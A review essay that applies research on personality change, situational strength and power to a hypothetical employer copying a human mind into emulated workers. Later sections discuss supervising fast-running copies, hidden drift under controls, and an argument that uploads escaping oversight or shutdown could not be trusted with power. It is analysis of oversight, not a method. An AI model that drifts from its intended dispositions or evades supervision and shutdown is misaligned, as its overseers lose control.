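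### German conscripts

Military service is a much closer human parallel to the employer's plan, because recruits enter an institution that controls where they live and what they do. In *Military Training and Personality Trait Development* (2012), Jackson, Thoemmes and colleagues followed a large sample of German males from high school onwards. Germany had conscription but let young men choose civilian service instead, so the researchers could compare recruits with peers who were also leaving school.

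The two groups differed before training because boys who were less agreeable, less neurotic and less open at school were more likely to enter the military. After training, the recruits were less agreeable than the control group, and they still were five years later. The groups changed in similar ways on other traits. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, quotes the researchers' conclusion that the maturity people credit to the army "may actually be best ascribed to the specific time period of young adulthood".

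Jackson described the changes as small, according to WashU's *Military service changes personality, makes vets less agreeable*. Men who chose the army may also have differed from those who chose civilian service in ways the questionnaires missed. Time noted that the results come from German males and that different people may enlist in countries without conscription. Civilian service was also a new environment, so comparing the two groups would not reveal changes that both kinds of service caused.

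Even so, the result matters to someone planning to copy a mind, for two reasons. First, the difference lasted after the men had gone back to work or college, so it looks like a change in the men and not just a reaction to army life. Second, the recruits ended up lower in agreeableness, the Big Five trait an employer seeking docile workers would want, even though an army runs on orders. Jackson suggested that this might help them in business, because less agreeable people are more likely to "fight their way up the corporate ladder", but few employers would want a million copies to do that.

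### Losing a job, moving and going to prison

Unemployment takes away deadlines, colleagues and a boss all at once, so it is a fair test of whether diligence depends on them. In the 2023 analysis, conscientiousness fell by 0.06 standard deviations among 980 people who became unemployed. Haehner and colleagues studied 14,379 and found no reliable change. Life satisfaction did drop, by 0.15 in the first year. This evidence suggests that people who become unemployed stay about as diligent but are less happy.

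But neither analysis separates long unemployment from short. Someone who found work within six weeks counts the same as someone still looking after five years, and an employer of copies should want to know about the second case. Bühler and colleagues mention a 2015 study by Boyce and others in which several traits, including conscientiousness, changed differently in men and women and didn't follow a straight line. An average over everyone who lost a job could easily miss a pattern like that.

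Moving by itself seems to change personality little. According to *Personality Development in Emerging Adulthood*, neither leaving home nor graduating from school changed young people's Big Five traits. Oeltjen and Kandler found that openness increased after a move, but only in people who had moved repeatedly.

These are moves within one society, by people who mostly wanted to go. Migrants and prisoners would be a better comparison for a copied mind, since many of them lose their language, their friends or their freedom to leave. Neither migration nor imprisonment is among the ten events, and the large surveys are poorly suited to studying them. Haehner and colleagues left out the German survey's refugee samples because its organisers had collected that data differently. Several of the surveys recruit people from ordinary households, which leaves out anyone already in prison, and participants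 who are later imprisoned are likely to drop out. So the best data on personality change come from milder upheavals, and there is much less survey data on the conditions most like those of a copy that cannot leave.

### How a role could change a person

Psychologists have good reasons to expect larger effects than they find. One theory, the social investment principle, holds that people change by committing to a role. A new employee faces clear expectations, such as arriving on time, and gets praise or a warning depending on whether she meets them. The more she cares about the role, the more the praise and warnings affect her.

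A related theory explains how her punctuality could become a trait. Each punctual morning is a state, a way of acting at one moment. After enough repetitions it becomes a habit, and the habit may then spread to other parts of her life, so that she starts to pay her bills on time too. On this account, an event changes a person's traits only if it changes what they do every day for a long time.

The rise in conscientiousness after starting work fits both theories. The findings on childbirth fit less well. Few roles are more demanding than a parent's, yet Haehner and colleagues found no rise in conscientiousness after childbirth, and Oeltjen and Kandler found that friends and relatives rated new parents as less conscientious than before.

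An old rival view attributes trait change to biological maturation alone. Set-point theories fall in between. They hold that each person has a largely genetic trait level and returns to it after a disturbance, though a strong enough disturbance may move the level itself. A set point would explain why effects fade within two years, but they would also fade if the new situation became ordinary too soon for the new behaviour to become a habit.

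Events should also have small effects in human lives because people tend to choose jobs and partners that suit them, which then require little change. *Longitudinal transactions between personality and occupational roles* spent five years following 640 Germans starting their first job, 2,854 changing jobs and 4,137 staying in the same job. Students and labour-market experts rated what each job demanded. Beginners and job changers tended to pick work that fitted their personalities. The evidence that jobs changed people was strongest among those who stayed. A single event is also only one of many influences on a person. Haehner and colleagues compare events to genes, each of which explains only a tiny part of the differences in personality.

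An employer of copies would remove most of these limits. A copy can't choose or leave its job, so it is like the stayers, except that its work may not suit it. A person who works full-time spends about a third of her waking hours at work. The rest of the time she is a friend, a mother or a football fan, and behaves differently. If a copy does nothing but work, every state it has belongs to one role. Running at 100 times human speed, it would do ten years of this work in about five weeks. If repeated states do become traits, emulated work could change a mind far more than any human job does, and the small effects in the surveys are not evidence against that.

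How the copies changed would depend on what their work rewarded. If an employer chose a mind for its carefulness but gave its copies credit for every payment they approved, the copies would practise approving, and the employer might unintentionally train them to be less careful.

### Averages that hide opposite changes

An average effect near zero can mean that an event changes nobody, or that it changes many people in opposite directions. Suppose a new job raises conscientiousness by 0.05 standard deviations on average, and individual changes vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.5. Then about 18% of people rise by more than half a standard deviation and about 14% fall by more than that. The average would be the same if everyone rose by 0.05.

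On these assumptions, an employer that copies a single mind has about a one in seven chance that the trait it paid for will fall substantially in nearly every worker.

Researchers can test for this kind of scatter. If people's changes were unrelated to their starting levels, the scatter in the example would raise the standard deviation of their scores from 1 to about 1.12. *Personality development beyond the mean* tested whether life events changed how much people varied, using data from 16,368 Germans and comparing people who had an event with their earlier selves and with a control group. Most effects were small or absent, which is evidence against large opposite reactions to ordinary events. The test can miss scatter, though, because in the example a correlation of only −.25 between people's starting levels and their changes would keep the standard deviation at 1.

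Events involving mental health were the exception, and after them people became more varied on all of the Big Five. Oeltjen and Kandler also found that people became less agreeable after a mental illness, according to themselves and people who knew them. So an employer has more reason to worry about a copy that finds its new existence distressing than about one that finds it merely unfamiliar.

Denissen and colleagues found that people's reactions to events varied significantly around the average, but no one is good at predicting these differences. *Individual Differences in Event-Related Personality Changes* used eight surveys of 90,934 people to look for characteristics that explain who changes after an event. Age and life satisfaction made a difference in more than one survey, but the typical characteristic shifted the change by only 0.007 standard deviations. Knowing a template's age,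 circumstances and personality would therefore barely improve the employer's forecast.

The results also depend on who rates the participants' personalities. Oeltjen and Kandler followed 623 people over four years, collecting ratings from the participants themselves and from up to three acquaintances of each. They measured 21 kinds of event and six traits, including honesty and humility, which the Big Five lacks. Almost every effect appeared either in people's own ratings or in their acquaintances', but not in both. Some effects may be due to chance because the study tested so many combinations, and the sample included only people who stayed for all three rounds. But the 89 samples in the 2023 analysis used only participants' own ratings. In Oeltjen and Kandler's study, drops in conscientiousness after family events appeared almost only in the acquaintances' ratings, so people may not notice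 when they become less reliable. Copies could likewise be honestly mistaken if their employer asked whether they had changed.

### Conditions no human has lived under

Several features of emulated work have no counterpart among the ten events.

The copy has no body, except for whatever the software imitates. Part of a diligent person's record is getting up when she is tired and working through a cold. A mind that never tires might not need that kind of self-control, or it might put the effort that self-control once took into its work.

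A copy running at 100 times human speed would wait 100 minutes of its own time for a manager who takes one minute to reply. Role theories depend on praise and correction to explain how people change, and such a copy would have to get most of its praise and correction from software or other copies.

Those other copies remember the same marriage and the same children. On its first day, each starts a new job, moves to a new home and loses its family, which may still be living with the original. The surveys estimate the effect of one event at a time. Haehner and colleagues warn that when events come close together, their method may attribute the effect of both to one, so the figures for a new job, a move and a separation can't be soundly added up.

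Finally, a copy may expect to be deleted. Unemployed people hope to find work, and retired people still plan for the next year. People who commit to a role usually expect something from it later, such as a promotion or a good reputation. A copy that will be deleted on Friday has little of that to look forward to, so under the social investment principle we would expect it to commit only weakly to its job. It might still work well out of habit or pride, but we can't tell from ordinary employment how long those last in someone with no future to plan for.

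The small effects in human studies support some confidence. People often change duties, colleagues and addresses, so these parts of the move will probably leave a template's traits much as they were. But the whole move could have a larger effect than those studies found, because the people they measured kept nearly everything else in their lives. The conscripts lost more of their former lives than most participants, and their agreeableness was still lower five years later. An employer should treat 0.05 standard deviations as the smallest change worth planning for, and leave enough margin for one several times larger.

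## How rules and supervision at work hide or bring out traits

Some of a template's traits may never have shown in the old job. A careless clerk looks careful in an office where the software rejects every mistake. If he moves to an office without that software, someone who has seen his work in both places may think his character has changed. Psychologists who study work have two theories about when a job lets traits show.

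### Cues and pressure

In 2003, Tett and Burnett set out trait activation theory, in which people express a trait when a situation offers cues relevant to it, and their response depends on how much of the trait they have. An angry customer is a cue for agreeableness, and unsorted invoices are a cue for conscientiousness. Looking after a lighthouse lamp offers no cue for agreeableness, so watching a keeper do it won't show whether he is agreeable. Rewards can override a trait even when the cue is present. A large enough bonus for patience will make an irritable clerk act patiently for as long as the firm pays it.

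Situational strength theory, which grew out of Mischel's work in the 1970s, concerns how strongly a situation pushes everyone toward the same act. *Dissecting Situational Strength* (Dalal, Meyer and colleagues, 2012), a report for the US Army, illustrates it with traffic lights. At a red light nearly everyone stops, so the situation is strong. At a yellow light the right action is less clear, and daring drivers speed up while cautious ones brake. Behavior at yellow lights is therefore a better guide to which drivers are cautious.

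*A Review and Synthesis of Situational Strength in the Organizational Sciences* (Meyer, Dalal and Hermida, 2010) sorts earlier research on the idea into four parts. The table applies them to Ruth's job of approving payments.

| Part | What it means | In Ruth's office |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | How easily workers can find and understand what the job requires | A manual lists every step of the second check |
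| Consistency | Whether the instructions agree with one another | The manual, the manager and the auditors all want the check done |
| Constraints | How far outside forces limit what workers can decide | The software holds a large payment until a second person signs |
| Consequences | How much depends on what workers do, for themselves or for others | Anyone who skips a check may be fired, and the firm may lose the money |

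If all four are high, almost anyone in the job will check almost every payment, and Ruth's record will look much like a careless colleague's. If the manager then starts hinting that speed matters more than the manual, and the software lets people sign for themselves, consistency and constraints fall, and the two records should start to differ.

In trait activation theory, a dull check that nobody would miss is a cue for conscientiousness, but nothing in Ruth's job brings out agreeableness until a furious supplier phones and begs her to skip the check. Her agreeableness then pulls her toward skipping it and her conscientiousness toward doing it. If no supplier has made such a call in twenty years, her record contains no evidence about whether she would give in.

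So weak situations leave room for every trait, whereas a cue brings out only the traits it bears on.

### Jobs that let personality show

In 2009 Meyer, Dalal and Silvia Bonaccio pooled studies of how well conscientiousness predicts job performance, and compared occupations by how strong a situation each one is. Dalal and colleagues report a correlation of .09 in extremely strong occupations, such as operating nuclear equipment or driving a subway train, and .24 in extremely weak ones, such as curating a museum or writing poetry. By the odds formula given earlier, a person who is more conscientious than the median has about a 53% chance of performing better than the median in the strong occupations and a 58% chance in the weak ones. Conscientiousness predicted performance better in occupations that allow more freedom, but still poorly.

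The three researchers published an *Erratum* to the paper in 2012. The research for the Army report ended in 2010, so its figures may predate the correction.

*The Person–Situation Debate Revisited* (Judge and Zapata, 2015) tested both theories together. Judge and Zapata collected 125 studies that had measured employees' personality and performance within a single occupation. The data for each of the Big Five traits covered between 11,369 and 19,607 people. For each occupation, they took ratings from O*NET, a database of job descriptions. Three ratings covered how loosely the work was structured: whether workers set their own tasks, how freely they made decisions, and how varied the work was. Three more covered the stakes, such as how serious an uncorrected mistake would be. Another six covered cues for particular traits, such as competition or angry customers. They then calculated how well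 these ratings predicted the strength of the link between each trait and performance.

In the table, a positive number means the trait predicted performance better in jobs with more of that feature, and "none" means no statistically reliable effect.

| Trait | Loosely structured work | High stakes | Cues that strengthened the link | Cues that weakened it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | +.30 | none | Independence, creativity, unpleasant people | Attention to detail |
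| Emotional stability | +.29 | none | Social skills, unpleasant people | none |
| Extraversion | +.35 | none | Social skills, competition, unpleasant people | Attention to detail |
| Agreeableness | +.42 | −.32 | Independence, detail, social skills, unpleasant people | Competition |
| Openness | +.20 | −.23 | Independence, creativity | none |

Judge and Zapata found that all five traits predicted job performance better where the work was loosely structured. The average correlation between agreeableness and performance was .11, but their model's estimate for the weakest situations was .31. High stakes had less effect than they expected from the theory, and didn't change how well conscientiousness predicted performance. In high-stakes jobs such as surgeon and ship's captain, careless people apparently don't become careful just because a mistake would be terrible. Strict procedures seem to hide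 the difference between careful and careless workers more than danger does.

However, Judge and Zapata measured how a mistake would affect other people, not what the boss would do to the worker, so their results do not test how much the threat of dismissal hides workers' traits.

They expected conscientiousness to matter more in jobs that require attention to detail, but it mattered less. When they separated the studies by the part of the trait that was measured, dutifulness and order did predict performance better in detailed work, while striving for achievement predicted it worse. They suggest that ambitious people get frustrated as clerks and inspectors. An employer who picks a template for her high score on conscientiousness may therefore have picked someone too ambitious for a job checking details.

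Competition was the only cue that weakened the link between agreeableness and performance, and the effect was large (−.40). This is a problem for an employer who wants agreeable copies in the fiercely competitive economy Hanson describes.

Both analyses compare different people in different occupations. Nobody in them moves from a strict job to a loose one, as a copy might. Ratings by occupation are also crude, because two cashiers in the same shop may have quite different supervisors, as Judge and Zapata acknowledge. A weaker link between trait and performance doesn't prove that people behaved alike, since performance also depends on things other than the behaviour a trait produces.

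### Whether strong situations make people act alike

In *The Strong Situation Hypothesis*, Cooper and Withey (2009) traced where psychologists got the idea that personality matters least in strong situations, and looked for evidence supporting it. They described a "gap between claim and evidence", because the idea had become conventional wisdom without much testing.

The central claim is that people's behaviour varies less in strong situations. Keeler, Kong and colleagues (2019), in *Situational Strength Interactions*, checked this in research on organisations. They found 132 articles whose arguments implied such an effect, and 100 of these reported enough to compare how much behaviour varied in weak and strong situations. The differences were mostly minimal, and where there was one, behaviour often varied more in the strong situation.

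In *Revisiting situational strength*, Li, Balliet and colleagues (2024) found the opposite in social dilemmas, laboratory games in which each player gains by being selfish but everyone does better if all cooperate. They fixed their methods in advance and pooled 301 sets of results from 25,670 people. Players' choices varied less in strong situations than in weak ones, and less in conditions that raters perceived as stronger.

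This is good evidence that clear rules and serious consequences can make people act alike, at least in a game where the experimenter controls nearly everything. It doesn't overturn the 2019 result, because offices are less controlled than games. An employer running copies would be somewhere in between, with game-like control over the software but office-like work.

In the questionnaire study in the Army report, Dalal and colleagues asked 588 full-time workers about their personality, how strong a situation their job was, and what they did at work beyond their duties. Conscientious people reported more helpful acts, such as assisting a supervisor without being asked, and as predicted the link was closer in weak situations. The effect was small, accounting for 1% to 2% of the differences between people in helpfulness. The researchers predicted the same pattern for harmful acts, such as passing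 confidential information to outsiders, but there conscientiousness made more difference in strong situations. All the answers were self-reports, and people may be less willing to admit misdeeds in a strict workplace, but harmful acts matter more to the employer than helpful ones.

Li's doctoral thesis, *Unlocking Personality* (2025), includes a study of tasks in which people could earn money by being dishonest. In those tasks, a strong situation could increase the differences in people's behavior, rather than make them behave alike, when it also gave them a good opportunity to express the relevant trait.

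Milgram's experiments suggest how supervision might hide or bring out traits. Nearly all the participants who chose the voltage themselves acted alike, but when the experimenter gave orders, some gave in and others didn't. Pressure makes people act alike if it is strong enough to move nearly everyone, but creates differences if it moves only some of them.

The evidence since 2009 has partly answered Cooper and Withey. Rules and structure often hide traits, especially in routine work, but we can't safely assume that more pressure always hides them more.

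### Two candidates in a strict office

A simple model shows what hidden traits do to the choice of a template. Let s be the strength of the situation, from 0 (no pressure at all) to 1 (complete control). Then

behaviour = (1 − s) × disposition + s × what the situation demands.

In a hypothetical case, Nora and Philip apply to be the template for copied minds that will check payments. Left alone, Nora would check 95% of payments and Philip 55%. The office requires them to check every payment.

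| Strength of situation | Nora checks | Philip checks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| .95 | 99.75% | 97.75% | 2 points |
| .5 | 97.5% | 77.5% | 20 points |
| .1 | 95.5% | 59.5% | 36 points |

In the strict office, both workers would get excellent reviews. If an employer copied Philip and put the copies in a much looser office, they would skip four checks in ten.

Someone with a complete log of the strict office could still tell the candidates apart, since Nora skips about 25 checks in 10,000 and Philip 225. But that works only if both faced the same pressure. If Philip's manager was a little stricter and held him at a strength of .994 instead of .95, his record would match Nora's exactly. To recover someone's disposition from the record, the employer has to solve the equation for it:

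disposition = (behaviour − s × demand) / (1 − s).

At a strength of .95, estimating the disposition means dividing by .05, so an error of one percentage point in the recorded behaviour becomes an error of 20 points in the estimate. At a strength of .1, the same error hardly grows.

In any workplace, the difference between two candidates' behavior is (1 − s) times the difference in their dispositions. The same factor therefore controls how much the choice of template matters and how much an employer can learn from a record from that workplace. A record earned under fixed procedures, regular pay and the threat of dismissal comes mostly from conditions in which almost anyone would have been good enough. The employer needs a good template most for work that nobody controls closely, and the old record contains the least information about such work.

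The table's range is probably wider than the range among human occupations. If chance influences and the spread of conscientiousness are the same everywhere, the correlations of .09 and .24 imply that the least constraining occupations leave about 2.7 times as much room for the trait as the most constraining. In the table, the room is 18 times as large at a strength of .1 as at .95. Averages for whole occupations surely understate the extremes, but most people have never moved from one end of the table to the other, as a copy could in an afternoon.

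If the demand in the formula is a bad one, it can hide Nora's good disposition just as much as a good demand hides Philip's bad one. Suppose a manager wants speed and presses people to check only 60% of payments. At a strength of .95, Nora then checks about 62% and Philip 60%.

The model treats strength as a feature of the workplace alone, but the same manager influences a docile employee more than a stubborn one. In effect, docile people have a higher s in every office. An employer who screens for docility chooses people whose records mostly reflect what their managers wanted, and whose own inclinations few people have seen. Psychologists have studied the personal side of strength less than the situational side. Dalal, Meyer and colleagues note in *Personality Strength and Situational Influences on Behavior* that researchers have rarely studied "personality strength" in organisations.

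The model also implies that an employer can learn more about a candidate's traits from periods when rules and supervision left the candidate free to choose how to act. Useful evidence might come from months when the manager's post was vacant, a spell of self-employment, or ten years as the unpaid treasurer of a club that never audited its accounts. O*NET rates judges, hairdressers and chief executives as having a lot of freedom to make decisions, and ticket agents and tyre builders as having little. Other things equal, a hairdresser's good record is better evidence of her own diligence than a ticket agent's is of his. Unsupervised periods are usually short, though, and chance affects an average over a few acts more than an average over thousands.

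Caplan's trial copies would not supply the missing evidence, because a threat of death is about as strong as a situation can get.

### Constant supervision, or none for years

An emulation could be supervised more closely than any human worker has been. The employer could log every action, block forbidden ones in software, and compare each copy with others doing the same task. It could also end a copy that disobeyed. There, s would be nearer to 1 than in any human job, and the choice of template would matter little while the controls lasted.

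But the controls would also hide drift, the gradual change of a copy away from its template. Suppose that years of dull work wear down a copy of Nora until, left alone, it would check only 55% of payments, as Philip would. With controls at a strength of .95, its recorded performance falls only from 99.75% to 97.75%, which a manager might blame on a bad month. The full 40-point drop, from 95% to 55%, would appear only when somebody switched off the controls or promoted the copy to a post without them. By then, perhaps thousands of other copies would have worn down in the same way.

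But employers might not be able to keep up this level of supervision. In a comment on Caplan's July 2016 post, Peter McCluskey supposed that a human owner checks on the copies once a day. Ordinary workers running much faster than humans would then go three or four of their own years between checks. He compared them to sailors on the longest voyages of a few centuries ago, and thought these conditions were very different from those under which slavery had worked well. Top managers, which he assumed would run even faster, would go millennia of their own time between checks.

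A copy that lives three or four years in a day runs at 1,100 to 1,500 times human speed. At 1,000 times human speed, an owner who wanted to check on the copy once in each of its days would have to do so every 86 seconds, around the clock. With the managers, the owner would have to check several times a second.

Running the copies fast weakens the four parts of situational strength unequally. Constraints built into software still hold because they run as fast as the copies do. Clarity fades because instructions written this morning don't cover the work the copies are doing by their third year, and consistency fades as old instructions begin to conflict with newer practice. Consequences from the owner arrive years late for the copies, if at all.

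A lack of feedback may matter in itself. Dalal and colleagues cite a 2002 study by LePine and others in which male-dominated teams made very aggressive decisions when they received no feedback on the task, but not when they did. The Army report also contains a survey in which workers who said their job gave them more or less structure than they preferred were less satisfied and more inclined to quit. The effect was weaker when the researchers calculated the mismatch themselves. A template who did well under clear instructions and liked having them may be a poor choice for a job where instructions come once every few years.

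An employer could appoint supervisors who run as fast as the workers, but they would have to be software too. If they were copies, the employer would need to know how they behave unsupervised. Adding more layers of supervision would leave the same question about whoever is at the top. Supervisors copied from the workers' own template would probably share any hidden fault in the workers.

The owner could also keep strict rules on everyone and accept slower decisions. McCluskey expected a company under that much human control to be too static to compete with one whose managers had more discretion. He may be wrong about some industries, such as payment checking, that don't need much discretion, but the pressure he describes would push owners hardest to loosen the rules for managers, the copies whose decisions matter most and whom they can check least.

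McCluskey expected these managers to treat the copies under them with empathy, for the same reasons that human managers do. He was less sure that they would act as if they had empathy for humans. Judge and Zapata's evidence suggests that the template's own traits would matter most in loosely structured work like this. An employer filling such a post would want a candidate with a long record of behaving well while answering to nobody, and the few people with anything like that record have mostly held power over others.

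## What power does to the people who gain it

Holding power may itself affect how people behave. Sturm and Antonakis (2014), in *Interpersonal Power*, define power as "having the discretion and the means to asymmetrically enforce one's will over others". By this definition, a manager gains power when she gets more options or more people depend on her. A copy that ran a department of other copies too fast for its owner to check would have many options and many copies depending on it.

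Psychologists and others disagree about what power does to people. Lord Acton held that it tends to corrupt, so a decent person who gains it gets worse. Others think it only removes the pressures that kept someone in line, revealing what the person was like all along. Sceptics think most of the effects are too small to measure or vanish when someone repeats the study.

The formula that blends a person's disposition with the demands of the situation helps to distinguish the claim that power reveals people from the claim that it corrupts them. If power reveals, it weakens the situation and leaves the disposition alone. Nora, who checks 95% of payments when nobody makes her, would then be a good manager, and Philip, who checks 55%, a bad one. If power corrupts, it changes the disposition, so Nora gets worse too, and may stay worse after she returns to her old job. An employer who had seen both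 of them only in a strict office would be surprised by Philip either way. An employer who already knows that someone is as careful as Nora without supervision should worry only about corruption.

### Dearnaley's case against trusting uploads

Roger Dearnaley (2023), in *3. Uploading*, argues that even the best human uploads, his word for emulations, "cannot be trusted" with superhuman capabilities. Having human desires, he writes, doesn't necessarily mean wanting other people's desires satisfied, which is what we call love. A mind that was safe with unlimited power would have no self-interested desires at all, and even very good parents have some. Societies cope with ordinary selfish people through law enforcement, but this works only because criminals are about as capable as everyone else. Uploads could run faster than the police, copy themselves and perhaps improve themselves. He concludes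 that uploads would need supervision by an artificial intelligence smarter than any of them, and that people should therefore first work out how to make such a system safe.

His historical evidence is about autocrats, chiefly Stalin. He writes that a "vanishingly small proportion" of them have served their citizens' well-being, but adds that they may be a biased sample. That bias alone could explain the record. Suppose 90% of people would rule decently, but the other 10% are a hundred times as likely to fight their way to absolute power. About 92% of autocrats would then be bad rulers, even if power had changed none of them. This selection doesn't apply to a docile clerk whom an employer copies and puts in charge, because she didn't fight for power. People who inherited absolute power would be a fairer comparison, though their upbringing prepared them for it.

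Dearnaley's argument doesn't depend entirely on corruption, however. He points out that people want security, admiration and good things for their relatives, and that dictators seldom retire because by then they have made too many enemies to give up power safely. Someone could start with ordinary wishes and end up clinging to office without her character getting worse. A commenter quoted in Issawiki's *Human safety problem* argues that human friendliness is largely a means of cooperating with people of similar power, and often breaks down when one of them gains much more. Wei Dai feared that people's values might lead to almost random judgments in strange conditions, but this commenter predicts a specific change, that people who gain much more power will often become less friendly.

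Two readers who replied to Dearnaley were less worried. One thought an emulated brain might be safer than an unfamiliar artificial network if researchers could read and edit every part of it, but admitted that experimenting on a human-like mind would be dystopian. The other suggested powering down uploads that cause trouble or copying them less often. Both remedies depend on someone still having power over the upload, and Dearnaley is mainly concerned with uploads that nobody can switch off.

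### Evidence that power reveals

*Power Reduces the Press of the Situation* (Galinsky, Magee and colleagues, 2008) describes a 2001 study by Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh that fits the second claim well. The study compared people with a communal attitude to relationships, who attend to what others need, with people who have an exchange attitude and expect a return for what they give. With power, the communal people became more generous and the exchange-minded people more self-serving. Without it, the two groups behaved alike.

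Galinsky and his colleagues ran five experiments, mostly with undergraduates. In one, 45 students did a dull task, making sentences out of jumbled words, and rated how interesting and enjoyable it was on a scale from 1 to 11. Most of them first saw ratings averaging 9.75, supposedly from ten earlier participants but actually invented by the researchers. Students who had written about a time when somebody had power over them rated the task 9.55 on average. Those who had written about having power themselves rated it 8.68, about the same as students who never saw the invented ratings (8.56). Remembering having power seems to have made students less influenced by their peers' opinions, but the comparison is between groups of only eleven and nine people.

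Another experiment, with 72 students, compared the effects of personality and circumstances. The researchers classified most of the students as cooperative or self-interested, based on how they chose to divide money. Each student then prepared to buy a factory from a seller with a reputation for being either very cooperative or very competitive. Some first recalled having power, and others learned that they would later manage and reward a subordinate. Before any bargaining, the students rated from 1 to 7 how much they would trust the seller and care about the relationship.

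| Student's position | Interest in a relationship with a cooperative seller | With a competitive seller |
|---|---|---|
| No power | 4.20 | 2.83 |
| Recalled having power | 4.00 | 4.10 |
| Expected to be a manager | 4.20 | 4.43 |

Students with and without power noticed the seller's reputation equally clearly, but only those without power reacted to it. Students' own type reliably predicted their answers only among those with power, where self-interested students were 0.82 points less interested in a relationship.

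The result about reputation is firmer than the result about personality. The estimated effect of a student's type differed by 1.28 points between students with power and those without, with a standard error of about 0.66, so the difference just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The experiment also measured what students intended to do, and none of them actually managed other people.

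In *Does power corrupt or enable?*, DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012) proposed that power's effect on selfishness depends on moral identity, meaning how central being a moral person is to someone's view of themselves. They tested this in a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment. When they felt powerful, people with a weak moral identity were more selfish and people with a strong one were less selfish. If this is right, an employer can safely put a copy in charge as long as the person copied cares about being moral. The employer would probably have to learn this by asking, and applicants who want to be the template for a million copies would know which answer to give.

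### Leaders who broke their own rule

Most studies of power have had low stakes, and many involved no actual power. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues gave business students in Switzerland real control over other students' pay.

Their first experiment had 478 participants. The researchers picked 162 at random as leaders, and each leader made one anonymous decision affecting followers in the same room. A leader with one follower could leave the pay as it was, give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or take 50 points and make the follower lose 60. Some leaders had three followers, who shared the loss. Some could also take 150 points, which made followers lose 180 in total. The researchers counted either kind of taking as corrupt because it made the group as a whole poorer.

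| Followers | Most the leader could take | Estimated chance of a corrupt choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 points | 39% |
| 3 | 50 points | 61% |
| 1 | 150 points | 59% |
| 3 | 150 points | 78% |

With groups of equal size, the difference between the top and bottom rows is equivalent to a correlation of about .40 for the effect of power. This is as large as the effects of hurry on helping and of the victim's distance on obedience in the classic experiments.

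The second experiment used 240 students and lasted 15 rounds. Before anyone knew who would lead, the researchers asked everyone what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3% chose taking. They announced the result, so every leader knew the standard, which nearly all had endorsed. They then appointed 168 leaders, each with one follower. After five rounds, 72 randomly chosen leaders each got two more followers, and after ten rounds they also got the option of taking 150 points.

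Among leaders who had said that taking was wrong, 53% of those with little power (one follower and a small prize) still did it at least once in the last ten rounds. Having more power raised this to 81%.

These two figures give a rough answer to the employer's question. If anyone who keeps a clean record with more power would also have kept one with less, then of every 100 leaders, 47 would have a clean record in the junior post, and 19 of those would keep it after promotion. A clean record with little power therefore raises the chance of a clean record with more from 19% to about 41%. An employer who copied someone with a clean record would still be more likely than not to see lapses from its managers. The calculation is illustrative, since it applies figures from students playing for money with strangers to a much larger job, but the students had far less to gain than somebody running a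 department.

Students who had scored as honest on personality questionnaires beforehand took less at the start. But the researchers found no sign that honesty reduced the effect of power, so honest leaders also got worse as they gained it. This conflicts with the finding on moral identity, perhaps because the two traits are different, or because 168 leaders were enough to detect an effect of power but too few to detect whether it differs between honest and dishonest people. Still, an employer should give more weight to the study in which leaders could actually take the money.

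Leaders who scored higher on conscientiousness and extraversion became corrupt faster. This result combines leaders with more and less power, and Bendahan and colleagues warn that it is hard to interpret. Still, it offers no reassurance to an employer who chose a template because she was diligent. They do not list agreeableness among the traits that made a difference in either direction.

They also found that power corrupted leaders more when their testosterone was high. *No evidence for an association of testosterone and cortisol hair concentrations* (2024) found no link between testosterone and how much people shared in a similar game, in a large group of young adults. That game didn't give some players more power than others, so it doesn't test the same claim, but the hormone result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

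### A worse person or a bigger prize

The word "corrupt" implies that the leaders changed. Bendahan and colleagues make this explicit in a model, in which a leader's satisfaction is

money gained − θ × (amount taken beyond what people accept).

Here θ is how much each point of wrongdoing troubles the leader, and they assume that it falls as power grows. If θ is 1.2, the guilt from taking 50 points is equivalent to losing 60, and the guilt from taking 150 is equivalent to losing 180, so the leader takes neither amount unless her conscience weakens.

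But conscience may work differently. Suppose breaking the rule at all troubles her as much as losing 100 points would, however much she takes. She then refuses 50 points and accepts 150, though she hasn't changed. The employer would have learned that she breaks the rule for a large enough gain, which the smaller temptation didn't reveal.

The second experiment fits this reading fairly well. The estimated probability that a leader would take from followers in all five rounds of a stage rose only from 20% to 25% with the extra followers, which could be due to chance. It then rose to 39% when the larger prize was added. In the first experiment, extra followers made a clear difference without a larger prize, but they also cut each victim's loss from 60 points to 20. Some people find it easier to take a little from several people than a lot from one.

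There is some direct evidence that power changes how people think. In *Does power corrupt the mind?*, Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019) also varied leaders' real control over payouts, and found that leaders with more followers reasoned about moral questions in a less principled way. People may reason this way because they have already decided to take the money.

Power could make a copy dishonest by weakening its conscience or by exposing it to larger temptations. Someone deciding whether to promote a copy may not need to know which, because real power nearly always brings larger temptations. The cause matters for what to do afterwards. If the copy gives in only to large temptations, the employer can make it honest again by removing them. If its conscience has weakened, it will also misbehave over small ones.

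### Remembering power and holding it

In many experiments on power, including three of the five by Galinsky and colleagues, researchers only ask people to write about a time when they had it. Participants may guess what the researchers expect and act accordingly. Remembering a week as team captain is also very different from having control over somebody now.

The method has a mixed record:

- FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, covers the well-known claim that powerful people are worse at seeing things from another person's point of view. A large joint project called Many Labs 3 repeated the study and found no evidence of the effect.
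- Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, repeated the same work with three groups. One leaned in the expected direction and two did not. The combined odds ratio was .85, with a margin of error from .55 to 1.33, which includes 1, the value for no effect.
- *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?* reports three studies with methods fixed in advance. In the first two, the exercises didn't even make people feel more powerful.
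- Mayiwar and Lai (2019), in *Replication of Study 1 in "Differentiating Social and Personal Power"*, tested 295 people where the original had 113. They failed to reproduce one of its two main results and partly reproduced the other. The original researchers answered in *Social and Personal Power* that the new data largely supported them.

Lammers and colleagues offer an explanation for such failures. They found that the effect of recalling power on people's confidence, disobedience and unethical behaviour depends on how easily the memory comes to mind, so a group with few such memories would show a smaller effect. This is plausible, but it also makes the method a poor guide to people who actually hold power and don't need to remember it.

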